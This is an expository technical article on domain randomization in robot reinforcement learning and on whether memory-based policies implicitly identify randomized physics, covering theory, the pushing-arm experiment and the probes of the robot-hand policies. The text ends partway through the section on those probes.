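# Domain randomization and implicit system identification in trained control policies

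## What is domain randomization, and what would it mean for a policy to identify a system?

Domain randomization is a way of training robot controllers in simulation. The simulator randomly changes its conditions, usually at the start of every practice attempt, so that a controller trains in thousands of slightly different worlds before it is used in the real one. Those conditions may be visual, such as textures, lighting and camera position, or physical, such as masses, friction and motor strength. After practice under many masses and frictions, a controller with a memory may come to carry information about the current mass and friction, although nobody trained it to estimate either. If that happens, training for robustness has produced something close to an *internal model*, which is a part of the controller whose state reproduces something in the outside world.

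The controller here is a *policy*, a neural network that maps sensor readings, and in some designs memory, to the robot's next action. Reinforcement learning trains it by letting it act, scoring the outcome with a reward function, and adjusting the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. For example, *Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated arm to grab a block and throw it two metres up and no higher, without giving the policy the block's weight.

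Learning such a throw on a physical arm would take many attempts, and the early ones could break something. Real experience is also slow to gather. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, mentions one collection of about 130,000 demonstrations that took 17 months and 13 robots. In simulation, by contrast, thousands of copies of a four-legged robot practising in parallel learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. This is the appeal of *sim-to-real transfer*, which means running a policy trained in simulation on a physical robot.

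The simulator is always somewhat wrong. Its behaviour depends on *dynamics parameters*, the physical constants that determine how the robot and its surroundings respond to an action, such as mass, friction, damping and motor strength. Engineers know some of these only roughly and others not at all, such as the mass of a block the robot has never held. Other errors arise because the simulator leaves out some of the physics. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that no choice of parameters can fix a model that omits the twisting of a cable. Roboticists call the overall mismatch between simulation and reality the *reality gap*. Reinforcement learning tends to widen it, because a policy that gets its reward by exploiting a quirk of the simulator will lose that reward on the real robot.

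### The training objective

Domain randomization responds by giving up on the one correct simulator. Write $\mu$ for the list of dynamics parameters and $\rho$ for the probability distribution from which the simulator draws them. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, stated the objective as an average within an average. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

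$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\big[\,J(\pi,\mu)\,\big], \qquad \text{where } J(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0+r_1+\dots+r_{T-1}\;\big|\;\pi,\mu\,\big].$$

The sum is the total reward over the $T$ steps of one attempt, or episode. The reward $r_t$ at step $t$ depends on the state $s_t$ of the robot and its surroundings and on the action $a_t$. Episodes can vary by chance even when the physics is fixed, so $J(\pi,\mu)$ averages the sum over the possible episodes under one fixed physics $\mu$. The outer average is over the physics. The same policy $\pi$ has to work for every draw of $\mu$, and it does not observe $\mu$.

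In practice, $\mu$ can contain many parameters. Peng and colleagues trained an arm to push a puck and randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each link of the arm (from 0.25 to 4 times its nominal value), the damping of each joint, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. Most stayed fixed for an episode, while sensor noise and the delay between actions varied at every step. The engineer has to choose the ranges, largely by trial and error. *Automatic domain randomization*, a later variant, widens the ranges as the policy improves.

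Preparing a controller for a whole family of possible systems is an older idea than deep learning. Control theorists' "scenario approach" optimized one controller against a sample of systems. According to *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026), the earlier methods fixed their sample at the outset, whereas domain randomization draws a new one for each episode. Domain randomization also optimizes average performance, so a policy can score well while failing badly under some rare combination of parameters. He and Xu describe variants that optimize the worst outcomes instead, which reduces ordinary performance somewhat.

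### Three kinds of policy for a block of unknown mass

A simple model of the throwing arm is a block of mass $m$ resting on a hand that pushes straight up. The policy sends a command $u$, which the motor turns into a force $ku$, where $k$ is the motor's strength. The block then accelerates upward at $ku/m - g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If the hand pushes over half a metre, the block needs a steady push of four times its weight to rise another metre and a half after release. With the same push, a block twice as heavy rises only half a metre after release, and a block half as heavy rises three and a half metres.

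The simplest policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, bases its action on the current observation only. Such a *memoryless policy* must use one rule that works tolerably well for every mass in the range. Ding (2021), in *Not Only Domain Randomization*, argues that a policy optimized for the average over $\rho$ is in general not optimal for any particular robot, even one whose physics lies well inside the training range. Very wide ranges make this compromise worse, and *Physical AI* warns that they produce cautious behaviour without fixing the failures engineers see in deployment.

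A memoryless policy can still handle an unknown mass through ordinary feedback. The block must leave the hand at about 5.4 metres per second whatever it weighs, so a policy that senses speed can push harder while the block is slow and ease off when it is fast, without estimating the mass. Good performance under random physics therefore doesn't prove that a policy has identified anything.

The obvious alternative is to measure. *System identification* is the estimation of a system's dynamics parameters from its inputs and outputs, and engineers have traditionally done it in advance, with test motions designed for the purpose. Yu and colleagues moved it into the control loop, which gives a policy of the form $\pi(a\mid s,\hat\mu)$, where $\hat\mu$ is a running estimate. They built it in two parts. A "universal policy" received the true $\mu$ as an extra input during training and so could learn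 a different throw for each mass. A separate network $\phi$ took a short stretch of recent states and actions, $H_i$, and learned to output the parameters $\mu_i$ that had produced it, by minimizing

$$\sum_i \lVert \phi(H_i)-\mu_i \rVert^2 .$$

This is ordinary supervised learning, which is possible because the true value is available in the simulator. When the system ran, the estimate replaced the true value at every time step, and three steps of history were enough to make it.

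The first version did much worse than the universal policy with the true parameters. The network $\phi$ had been trained only on motions from a policy that received the correct $\mu$. A wrong estimate made the arm move in a way that was absent from this training data, which made the next estimate worse. Yu and colleagues therefore generated new training data using the network's own estimates, including their errors, and trained $\phi$ again. After three to five rounds, the combined system came close to the universal policy with the true parameters on four tasks: the throwing arm, a double inverted pendulum, a cart that swings up a pole, and a one-legged hopper on ground of unknown friction. When the friction changed for ten metres of the hopper's track, the estimate changed too, and the hopper did worse if the researchers held its friction input at the old value. They ran all of these tests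 in simulation.

They also tested the cart-pole with poles of up to 1.4 metres, where training had stopped at 0.8, and with heavier weights at the tip. In that range, the system running on its own estimates clearly outperformed the universal policy that received the true values. They tentatively suggest that $\phi$ was in effect switching between behaviours the policy already had. If so, an inaccurate estimate can sometimes be more useful to a policy than the true value.

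Explicit estimation is also difficult because different parameter values can produce the same motion. The simple block's acceleration depends on $k$ and $m$ only through the ratio $k/m$, so a strong motor moves a heavy block exactly as a weak motor moves a light one. The arm needs only the ratio, but observing the motion can't reveal $k$ and $m$ separately. Ding makes the same point about joint friction and link mass and calls the direct estimation of $\mu$ ill-posed for this reason. Explicit estimation also requires choosing which parameters to estimate, and Peng and colleagues doubted that any such list would hold up in the real world.

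They preferred a policy of the form $\pi(a\mid s,z)$, where $z_t = z(h_t)$ is a summary of the history $h_t$ of past states and actions, and where reward alone shapes the summary. The usual device is a *recurrent network*. At each time step it combines the new observation and the last action with a list of numbers left over from the step before:

$$z_t = f(z_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}).$$

That list, the *hidden state*, is the policy's only memory. Nobody assigns a meaning to its entries. The training algorithm traces the effect of later rewards back through the earlier steps and adjusts $f$, so information tends to survive in $z$ if keeping it led to better actions. For the block, the relevant information is available quickly, because a known command and the measured change of speed that follows it together determine $k/m$, though neither is enough alone.

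The idea predates its use with randomized robots. In *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks*, Heess, Hunt and colleagues (2015) trained policies to swing up a pole on a simulated cart. The pole's length changed between episodes, and the policies could not observe it. A policy with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that retains information over many steps, solved the task every time, while a memoryless one failed entirely. That contrast overstates the role of pole length, because the policies were also denied all velocities, which a memoryless network cannot recover either. With velocities supplied, a memoryless policy partly solved the task, but less reliably than the recurrent one, a fairer comparison that the paper covers in one sentence. Heess and colleagues described the recurrent network as performing system identification based on its behaviour,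 and did not report looking for the pole length in its hidden state.

Two years later, Peng and colleagues combined the recurrent policy with randomized dynamics and a physical arm, and described system identification as "implicitly embedded" in such a policy. Yu and colleagues had considered the same end-to-end design but rejected it because they conjectured that two moderately sized networks, one with supervised targets, would learn faster than one large network trained by reinforcement learning. Ding similarly objects that a policy trained on reward alone makes no use of the exact value of $\mu$, which is available in the simulator. Peng and colleagues used $\mu$ indirectly, by giving it to the critic but not to the policy. The critic is a second network that predicts how much reward will follow an action, and these predictions guide changes to the policy during training. Information that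 is available in the simulator but that the real robot cannot sense is called *privileged information*.

### What would count as implicit system identification

*Implicit system identification* means that a policy's memory comes to carry information about the dynamics parameters $\mu$ without being trained to estimate them. The mutual information $I(z_t;\mu)$ measures how much knowing the hidden state $z_t$ reduces uncertainty about $\mu$. It should start at or near zero, because the simulator draws $\mu$ independently of the blank memory, and grow as the robot interacts with its surroundings. It can never exceed the information about $\mu$ in the history $h_t$ from which the network computes $z_t$. An ideal observer of that history would hold a *belief*, the probability distribution $p(\mu\mid h_t)$ over the unknown parameters. Heess and colleagues note that maintaining a belief explicitly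 requires a model of the system and much computation. A hidden state is a substitute that needs less computation, but experiments are needed to determine how closely it resembles a belief.

The standard tool is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from a network's hidden state. The researcher freezes the trained policy, runs it through many simulated episodes with known $\mu$, and records $z_t$ at each step. They then fit the probe, often just a weighted sum of the entries of $z_t$, on some of the episodes. Its accuracy on the remaining episodes indicates how much information about $\mu$ is available in the hidden state.

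Two baselines guard against reading too much into a good probe score. The first is a probe on the current observation alone. A heavy block may make the arm sag visibly, in which case a single observation reveals the mass and memory has added nothing. For the same reason, it matters whether the score grows over time. The second baseline is a probe on an untrained recurrent network, which mixes the recent past into its state even with random weights, so the state contains some information about the physics without any training.

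The term "implicit identification" is also used more loosely. *Context is Everything* (Evans, Thankaraj and Pinto, 2022) applies it to a short code that one network computes from sample interactions and that helps a second network predict the next state. Neither network is given the true parameters, but the training target is to predict the dynamics, so it is less surprising that the code describes the dynamics. Rapid motor adaptation, a method for walking robots, goes further and trains a module to reproduce a code (the *extrinsics vector*) that another network derives from privileged information. The recurrent policy of Peng and colleagues fits the strict sense, since the critic's knowledge of $\mu$ affected training but no part of the objective required the policy's memory to match $\mu$.

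### How common these methods are in 2026

There is no reliable count of how often the field uses domain randomization, and He and Xu caution that the proportions in their own collection do not estimate how common a method is. Practitioners, however, describe randomization as routine. *FADA* (Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues, 2026) calls it standard for humanoid walking and whole-body control. The humanoid robot company Figure's announcement, *Introducing Helix 02*, describes a low-level controller trained entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments with extensive randomization. According to *Physical AI*, walking policies trained with randomized dynamics and learned motor models now routinely transfer without further training on the robot, while manipulation, where contact and deformation are harder to simulate, typically still needs some real data.

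Estimation from history is also common, though often without the recurrent network used in 2017. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) encodes a window of recent observations with a convolutional network and treats this as usual practice for robust legged robots. Other groups use transformers. Many of these systems also learn from more than reward. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) names two major paradigms, randomization and teacher–student learning, in which a student policy with ordinary sensors imitates a teacher that had privileged information. Xie and colleagues list a further group that learns by predicting terrain or future states. Policies whose memory is trained by reward alone are therefore only part of current practice. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent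 Neural Policies*, write that the mechanisms behind the robustness of recurrent policies remain poorly understood.

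## Why would varied physics in training push a policy to identify the physics it faces?

How much a policy gains from identifying its physics depends on how far that physics varies. A system with a single unknown number is enough to show this. Let $x$ be a quantity that a controller must hold at zero, such as the tilt of a balanced pole, and let

$$x(t+1)=a\,x(t)+b\,u(t),\qquad a=2.$$

Without control, $x$ doubles at every step. The command $u$ pushes it back, and $b$ is the strength of the motor that carries out the command. The designer knows $a$ but not $b$, and the simulator draws a new positive $b$ for each episode.

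### One gain for every motor

The simplest controller has no memory and pushes in proportion to the error, $u=-kx$, with the gain $k$ fixed in advance. Substituting this gives

$$x(t+1)=(a-bk)\,x(t),$$

so $x$ shrinks only if $a-1<bk<a+1$, which here means $1<bk<3$. Below that window the push is too weak to stop the doubling. Above it, each push overshoots zero and leaves a larger error on the other side. A gain that works for every $b$ from $b_{\min}$ to $b_{\max}$ must satisfy

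$$\frac{a-1}{b_{\min}}<k<\frac{a+1}{b_{\max}},$$

and such a gain exists only if $b_{\max}/b_{\min}<(a+1)/(a-1)=3$.

For $b$ between 1 and 2, any $k$ between 1 and 1.5 works. With $k=4/3$, for instance, $x$ loses at least a third of its size at every step, whichever motor the simulator drew. For $b$ between 1 and 4, the gain would have to be above 1 and below 0.75, so none works. The least bad choice is $k=0.8$, and with it $x$ still grows by 20% a step at both ends of the range. (The bound covers linear rules only. A neural network can apply different gains at different values of $x$, so this doesn't prove that every memoryless network must fail.)

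A controller with memory can do much better, because one step gives away the motor's strength:

$$b=\frac{x(1)-2x(0)}{u(0)}.$$

Suppose $x(0)=1$, the controller tries $u(0)=-1$, and the motor has $b=4$. Then $x(1)=2-4=-2$, and the formula gives $(-2-2)/(-1)=4$. The controller pushes with $u(1)=-2x(1)/b=1$, and $x(2)=-4+4=0$. The same two steps work for any $b$ other than zero. Once $x$ is at zero, the controller stops pushing, and a step without a push contains no information about $b$. If something may disturb $x$ later, the controller does better to keep its estimate of $b$ than to work it out again.

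A narrow range therefore calls only for a cautious gain, while a wide one calls for memory. Whether it calls for an *estimate* is less clear. The rule $u(t)=0.4\,u(t-1)-0.8\,x(t)$ remembers nothing but its own last command, and it gives

$$x(t+1)=(2.4-0.8b)\,x(t)-0.8\,x(t-1).$$

With this rule, the swings shrink by about a tenth per step for every $b$ from 1 to 4. The rule is slower than identifying the motor, but it works where every fixed gain fails, and it never computes $b$. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, where $b=1$ and $a$ is unknown, either $1.1$ or $-1.1$. No fixed gain stabilizes both systems, but the rule $u(t)=-0.21\,x(t-1)$ does. They also ran policy gradient, the standard reward-driven training method, on ten linearized pendulums with random masses and lengths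 between 0.5 and 5. The cost fell substantially only once the controller could use the current state and the four before it.

Linear controllers with memory can fail too. Fujinami and colleagues report that if $b$ may be either $1.1$ or $-1.1$, so that the direction of the motor's push is unknown, no linear controller stabilizes the system (theirs has $a=1$), however long its memory. The estimation formula works even when the sign is unknown, at least if noise is small, because it divides one remembered quantity by another and so isn't linear. This is the clearest case in which varied physics requires something like identification.

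### The belief as a summary of the past

With noise in the system, one step is no longer enough to determine $b$. Suppose $b$ is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and each step adds a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1. After $x(0)=1$ and $u(0)=-1$, the expected value of $x(1)$ is 1 for a motor with $b=1$ and $-2$ for a motor with $b=4$. If the controller then observes $x(1)=-1$, Bayes' rule puts the probability of $b=4$ at about 82%. A smaller first push of $-0.1$ would have been much less informative. The two expected values would be 1.9 and 1.6, and even observing exactly 1.6 would raise the probability of $b=4$ only to 51%.

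The general setting is a *partially observed* decision problem. The policy observes the state $s_t$ but not the dynamics parameters $\mu$, which stay constant within an episode. Write $\beta_t(\mu)$ for the belief $p(\mu\mid h_t)$. Each new observation updates it by

$$\beta_{t+1}(\mu)\;\propto\;\beta_t(\mu)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\mu).$$

The rest of the history can be thrown away. The probability of the next state, given everything so far, is the average of $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\mu)$ weighted by $\beta_t$. The next belief follows from the current belief, the action and the new state. The pair $(s_t,\beta_t)$ therefore predicts its own future as well as the full history does, and a policy that uses only this pair can be optimal. Its value satisfies

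$$V_t(s,\beta)=\max_a\Big\{\,r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s',\beta')\big]\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\beta'$ the updated belief. Researchers call this a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. The hidden parameters have disappeared from the problem, at the price of a much larger state, because a whole probability distribution is now part of it.

Information also has value in this equation. An action changes $\beta'$ as well as $s'$, so a firm first push can be worthwhile despite a worse immediate result if it makes later pushes more accurate. Control theorists have studied this double role of actions, called dual control, since about 1960. Fujinami and colleagues observe that domain randomization becomes similar to dual control once the policy can be any function of the history, and that the general problem is intractable. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive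 Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, likewise note that computing an optimal policy over beliefs is infeasible for all but the simplest tasks.

### How reward training can stand in for Bayes' rule

Training a robot doesn't involve solving that equation, but we have reason to expect something close to its solution because of how the simulator produces training data.

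Suppose we run many episodes of the noisy system, half with $b=1$ and half with $b=4$, and select those in which $x(1)$ came out near $-1$ after the push of $-1$. About 82% of them have $b=4$, because the strong motor produces that value more often. This proportion is the belief that $b=4$. Training adjusts the policy's next action to do well on average over the selected episodes. If the only aim were to minimize $x(2)^2$, the best next push would be about 0.52, close to the 0.5 that suits $b=4$ and far from the 2 that suits $b=1$. The training algorithm can find 0.52 by trial and error, without using Bayes' rule, as long as the policy has memory and so can respond differently to different histories.

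Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked this argument out in general. Their subject is *meta-learning*, in which a network trains on many randomly drawn tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Domain randomization with a recurrent policy has this form, with each draw of the physics as a task. For prediction the proof is short. Let $\theta$ index the tasks and $\tau$ be a sequence of observations. A network that assigns probability $\pi(\tau)$ to the sequence pays the loss $-\log\pi(\tau)$, and its expected loss over random tasks is

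$$-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\log\pi(\tau)=-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\pi(\tau),$$

where $P(\tau)$ is the average of $P(\tau\mid\theta)$ over the tasks. The minimum is at $\pi(\tau)=P(\tau)$. Conditioning this average on the observations so far gives exactly the Bayesian prediction, in which every task counts in proportion to its posterior probability. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as already filtered by Bayes' rule, so that a hard inference problem turns into ordinary regression. For decisions, they combine the same sampling with a method for improving the policy.

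*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) states that a trained network behaves Bayes-optimally only if some setting of its weights can represent the optimal solution and training converges to it. Even then, the policy is optimal only on average over the distribution used in the simulator. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such agents are indifferent to risk and, in unfamiliar situations, act as if they knew how uncertain they were. Nothing in this training inherently makes a robot policy more careful when the real friction lies outside the training range.

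### What theory guarantees for domain randomization

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) asked how much reward such a policy would lose on the real robot. They model the simulator as a set of $M$ possible environments, draw one uniformly at random at the start of each episode, and assume that training returns the best possible history-dependent policy for this distribution. The *sim-to-real gap* is the reward that the best policy for the real environment would collect there over $H$ steps, minus the reward that the trained policy would collect. The reward at each step is at most 1, so the gap can't exceed $H$.

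Their bounds depend on how easy the environments are to tell apart. Suppose that for any two of them there is some state and action after which the probabilities of the next state differ by at least $\delta$. Then the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{D\,M^3\,\log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $D$ bounds the expected time that it takes to get from any state to any other under a suitable policy. The episode length $H$ appears only inside logarithms, so the loss hardly grows with the length of the episode. This fits a policy that pays once to find out where it is and then acts optimally. Without the separation condition, some environments may be too alike to distinguish, and the bound becomes $D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$. That still means a loss *per step* that falls towards zero in long episodes. It can't be improved much as far as $H$ is concerned,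 since Chen and colleagues also construct sets of environments on which every policy, with any memory, loses on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$.

They state that this requires both randomization and memory. A policy trained without randomization hasn't been trained in some of the environments, and a policy without memory can't adjust to the one it is in, so in the worst case either policy's loss grows in proportion to $H$.

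Chen and colleagues prove that the trained policy must perform nearly as well as one that identifies its environment, but they don't prove that it identifies anything itself. They first construct a *base policy* by hand. In the separated case, it visits the informative states, eliminates the environments that don't fit, and then follows the optimal policy for the one that remains. Suppose this base policy loses at most $C$ in every environment. The trained policy has the lowest average loss across the $M$ environments, so its average loss is also at most $C$. No loss is negative, so its loss in any single environment is at most $MC$. The proof uses no other facts about the trained policy, and Chen and colleagues write that they don't know exactly what it does.

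The assumptions are strong. The real world has to be one of the simulated environments, but the simulators described in the previous section leave out some of the physics. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other in bounded time, which isn't true of a robot that has fallen and can't get up. Without this condition, the gap can be of order $H$. Real randomizers draw friction from a continuous range, so $M$ is infinite. In that case, Chen and colleagues require that the trained policy's performance varies smoothly among environments close to the real one. The main term of the bound is then divided by the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one, so very wide ranges weaken the guarantee.

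Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, derive a tighter version of the bound for separated environments, but object that it still grows as $M^3$, where $M$ is the number of candidate simulators, so ten times as many simulators make it about a thousand times weaker. They attribute this partly to uniform randomization ignoring any data already recorded on the real robot, and propose fitting the randomization to such data first. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) remarks that all the bounds for domain randomization that its authors know of need at least a finite set of actions, while most robots have continuous ones. *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2023) extends the sim-to-real theory to continuous systems, but only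 linear ones.

### Does training find the belief?

The belief argument shows that a belief is *sufficient* for optimal action, but not that training will find the optimal policy or that a network which acts optimally stores the belief in a readable form. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested both points on problems small enough to have an exact Bayesian solution.

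The experiments used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. In a prediction task, the network received draws from a distribution with unknown parameters and gave probabilities for the next draw. In a bandit task, it repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had newly drawn parameters. The networks were LSTMs, with 32 memory units for prediction and 256 for the bandits. The exact solution needs very little memory. For slot machines that either pay or don't, counting the wins and losses on each arm is enough.

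The trained networks behaved almost identically to the exact solution across ten training runs per task. To compare their internal states, Mikulik and colleagues used *simulation*, a concept from computer science. One machine simulates another if every state of the second corresponds to a state of the first that produces the same outputs and the same transitions. They trained a small network to translate LSTM states into Bayesian states, and another to do the reverse. They measured how far the translated states were from the true ones, and how much the outputs changed when a machine ran from the translated state.

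Translation from the LSTM to the Bayesian solution worked very well, but the reverse was often inaccurate, probably because the LSTM stores more information than it needs. A Bayesian observer of coin tosses ends up in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter. An LSTM may end up in two different states, since nothing in training penalizes this. The LSTM's memory therefore contained the Bayesian belief and also details of the past that the belief leaves out.

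In their bandit tasks, the states of untrained LSTMs often translated into Bayesian states about as well as those of trained ones, which weakens the evidence from decoding. A large random network tends to map each history to a different memory state, and a flexible enough translator can compute the belief from that state. Studies that probe robot policies therefore need to probe untrained networks as a baseline.

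Kuo and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on a wider set of tasks and got results less favourable to training on reward alone. They compared a recurrent network trained only on reward with one whose memory learned to predict the next observation and reward. Both came close to the optimal score on most tasks, but the memory of the reward-trained network was consistently further from the true belief. The networks also behaved differently in one task, the *oracle bandit*. In this task, one of ten arms pays 5 and the others pay 1. An eleventh arm pays at most 1, and the exact amount indicates which arm pays 5. The best strategy is to pull the eleventh arm once and then pull the arm it indicates. The reward-trained network learned to pull the eleventh arm but did not use the result consistently, and only the network trained on prediction found the optimal policy. The convergence requirement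 therefore looks most doubtful for policies that have to act to get information.

The task closest to robotics in their set was a cart on a track with a hidden goal at one end, and the network had to infer which end from noisy rewards. Both kinds of network scored near the optimum, and the reward-trained one's memory again matched the belief less closely.

For linear systems, there are now proofs that training can produce an internal estimate of the system's state. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, proved that when a two-layer linear network learns to predict a system's future outputs from its past inputs and outputs, its hidden layer comes to approximate the estimate of a Kalman filter, the optimal method for tracking the state of a linear system through Gaussian noise. The two match up to a change of coordinates, which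 a linear probe could undo. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, obtained a near-optimal representation of the state by predicting only the accumulated costs, a training signal much closer to reward. Both results concern the changing state of one system with fixed parameters. They don't extend to the unknown motor simply by treating $b$ as part of the state, because the product $b\,u$ then makes the system nonlinear. Whether training on reward leads a policy to store an estimate of randomized physics remains an empirical question.

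### The pushing experiment

Peng and colleagues ran a behavioural test with a robot arm that had to push a puck to within seven centimetres of a random target on a table. They trained four kinds of policy only in simulation, then tested them in simulation with random physics and on a real Fetch arm whose motions differed visibly from the simulated ones. The first policy was a recurrent network (an LSTM), the second saw only the current state, and the third also saw the eight previous states and actions. The fourth was memoryless and trained without randomization.

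| Policy | Randomized training | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Robot trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | yes | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Memoryless, with eight past steps as input | yes | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless | yes | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless | no | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The ranking matches what the theory predicts, and the LSTM performed almost as well on the real arm as in simulation. When the researchers taped a packet of crisps under the puck, which changed its friction and the way it slid, the LSTM still succeeded in 91% of attempts.

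The largest difference in the table, however, comes from randomization alone. It raised the memoryless policy's success rate on the robot from zero to 67%, presumably by making the policy cautious, as a well-chosen fixed gain would. Memory added another 22 percentage points, but the evidence for this is weak. The LSTM succeeded in 25 of 28 trials and the memoryless policy in 8 of 12. If the two were equally good, chance would still produce a lead at least this large about one time in ten. The same is true of the LSTM's lead over the policy with eight past steps.

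Peng and colleagues also retrained the LSTM, removing one source of variation at a time. Success on the robot fell to 64% with fixed link masses and to 48% with fixed puck friction. The largest drops were to 29% with a fixed delay between actions and to 25% without sensor noise. Both the delay and the noise vary from step to step, so a policy can at best learn how large the variation tends to be. Much of the benefit of randomization here may therefore have come from learning to tolerate unpredictable disturbances rather than from identifying a constant.

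Peng and colleagues did not test an LSTM trained without randomization, which would have separated the two effects. Memory can also help an arm in ways other than identifying its physics, such as averaging out sensor noise. Success rates can't distinguish between these ways, so telling them apart requires examining the hidden state.

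## What do the memories of the robot-hand policies contain?

In two studies, from 2018 and 2019, OpenAI's robotics team checked whether the memory of policies controlling the Shadow Dexterous Hand contained information about the randomized physics. This robot hand has five fingers moved by 20 pairs of tendons. The studies are old for this field, but they are still the most detailed evidence of their kind.

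### The block-turning hand

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a policy to turn a block on the hand's palm to a target orientation, with a new target after each success. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row. The policy received the positions of the fingertips and the block, and the rotation still needed, about twelve times a second. It did not receive touch readings, joint angles or velocities.

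The simulator randomly changed the physics for every episode, varying the block's dimensions by up to 5%, the masses of the block and of the hand's parts by up to 50%, and friction by up to 30%. Joint damping ranged from 0.3 to 3 times its normal value, and motor strength, joint limits and gravity also varied. Andrychowicz and colleagues added sensor noise, delays, slack in the motors and small random pushes on the block. Training took much longer as a result, about 100 years of simulated experience compared with about 3 years without randomization, according to OpenAI's own summary, *Learning dexterity* (2018).

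The policy was an LSTM so that it could adjust to properties that stay constant throughout an episode. In simulation, the LSTM achieved about twice as many rotations as a memoryless policy. On the physical hand, its median over ten trials was 13 targets, compared with 3 and 3.5 for two memoryless policies. Those trials took place at different times, and repairs often changed the hand in between, so the hand's condition may explain some of the difference.

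A footnote reports that in a simulator without randomization, the memoryless policy and the LSTM reached the same performance in the same time. The observations lacked velocities there too, so inferring velocities can't by itself explain the LSTM's advantage under randomization. Memory helped when conditions varied, but as in the pushing experiment, those conditions included noise and delays as well as constants.

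Andrychowicz and colleagues also reported, in a single sentence, that after five seconds of simulated handling they could predict from the LSTM's hidden state whether the block was bigger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. That is a good score, since the blocks differed from the normal size by at most 5%. But some of the information may have come from the current observation rather than memory, because a fingertip resting on a bigger block is further from the block's centre. They reported no probe on the current observation alone, so the result doesn't show how much memory contributed.

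### How automatic domain randomization widens the ranges

The engineers had chosen the randomization ranges for the block by hand. A year later, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm called automatic domain randomization (ADR) to choose them.

ADR gives each parameter $\lambda_i$ a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$, and the simulator draws the parameter uniformly between them. At the start, both limits equal a value calibrated on the real hand, so nothing varies. The algorithm then repeats the following steps throughout training:

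1. In about half of the episodes, it picks one parameter at random, sets it to one of its two limits and draws all the others as usual.
2. It records how many targets the policy reaches.
3. Once it has 240 results for the same limit, it takes their average. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the limit outward by 0.02. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the limit inward by the same amount.

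The steps are small. For cube size, one of them changes the limit by about 0.3%. The policy thus always trains on physics that it can mostly handle. Akkaya and colleagues measured the overall breadth by what they call ADR entropy,

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\big),$$

which is the average logarithm of the width over all $d$ parameters. A value of $-0.88$ corresponds to a typical width of 0.41 on the algorithm's internal scale, and a value of $0.31$ to a width of 1.36.

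"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" expects wide randomization ranges to make a policy identify the dynamics of its environment. Its reasoning is that a network of limited size can't memorize a separate solution for every environment, so once the environments are varied enough, it has to learn a general way of adjusting to the one it is in. The paper calls this "emergent meta-learning" and defines it as learning about the dynamics during a trial, which it notes others call online system identification.

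They used ADR to train policies for the block and for a Rubik's cube. An ordinary solving program worked out the moves for the cube. The policy had to carry them out with the fingers, either by *flipping* the cube to bring another face to the top or by *rotating* the top face a quarter-turn. The training goal was reward, not any estimate of the physics. (The best policies also went through rounds of copying, in which a new network learned to imitate the old one's actions, but the physical parameters weren't a target there either.)

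### What the probe found

An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from step to step, a hidden state $h$ and a cell state $c$, each with 1,024 entries in these policies. Akkaya and colleagues trained a probe on their sum, $z=h+c$. The probe was a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units that predicted whether a given parameter was above or below its average. They collected memory states at steps 1, 30, 60 and 120 of a trial, the last of which came after 9.6 seconds at 0.08 seconds per step. They tested the probe on environments with newly drawn parameter values.

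The four parameters were the cube's size, its mass, the strength of gravity and the simulator's time step. The ranges were much wider than in 2018. The Rubik's cube measured between 49 and 66 millimetres and weighed between 36 and 158 grams, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with 9.8 on Earth.

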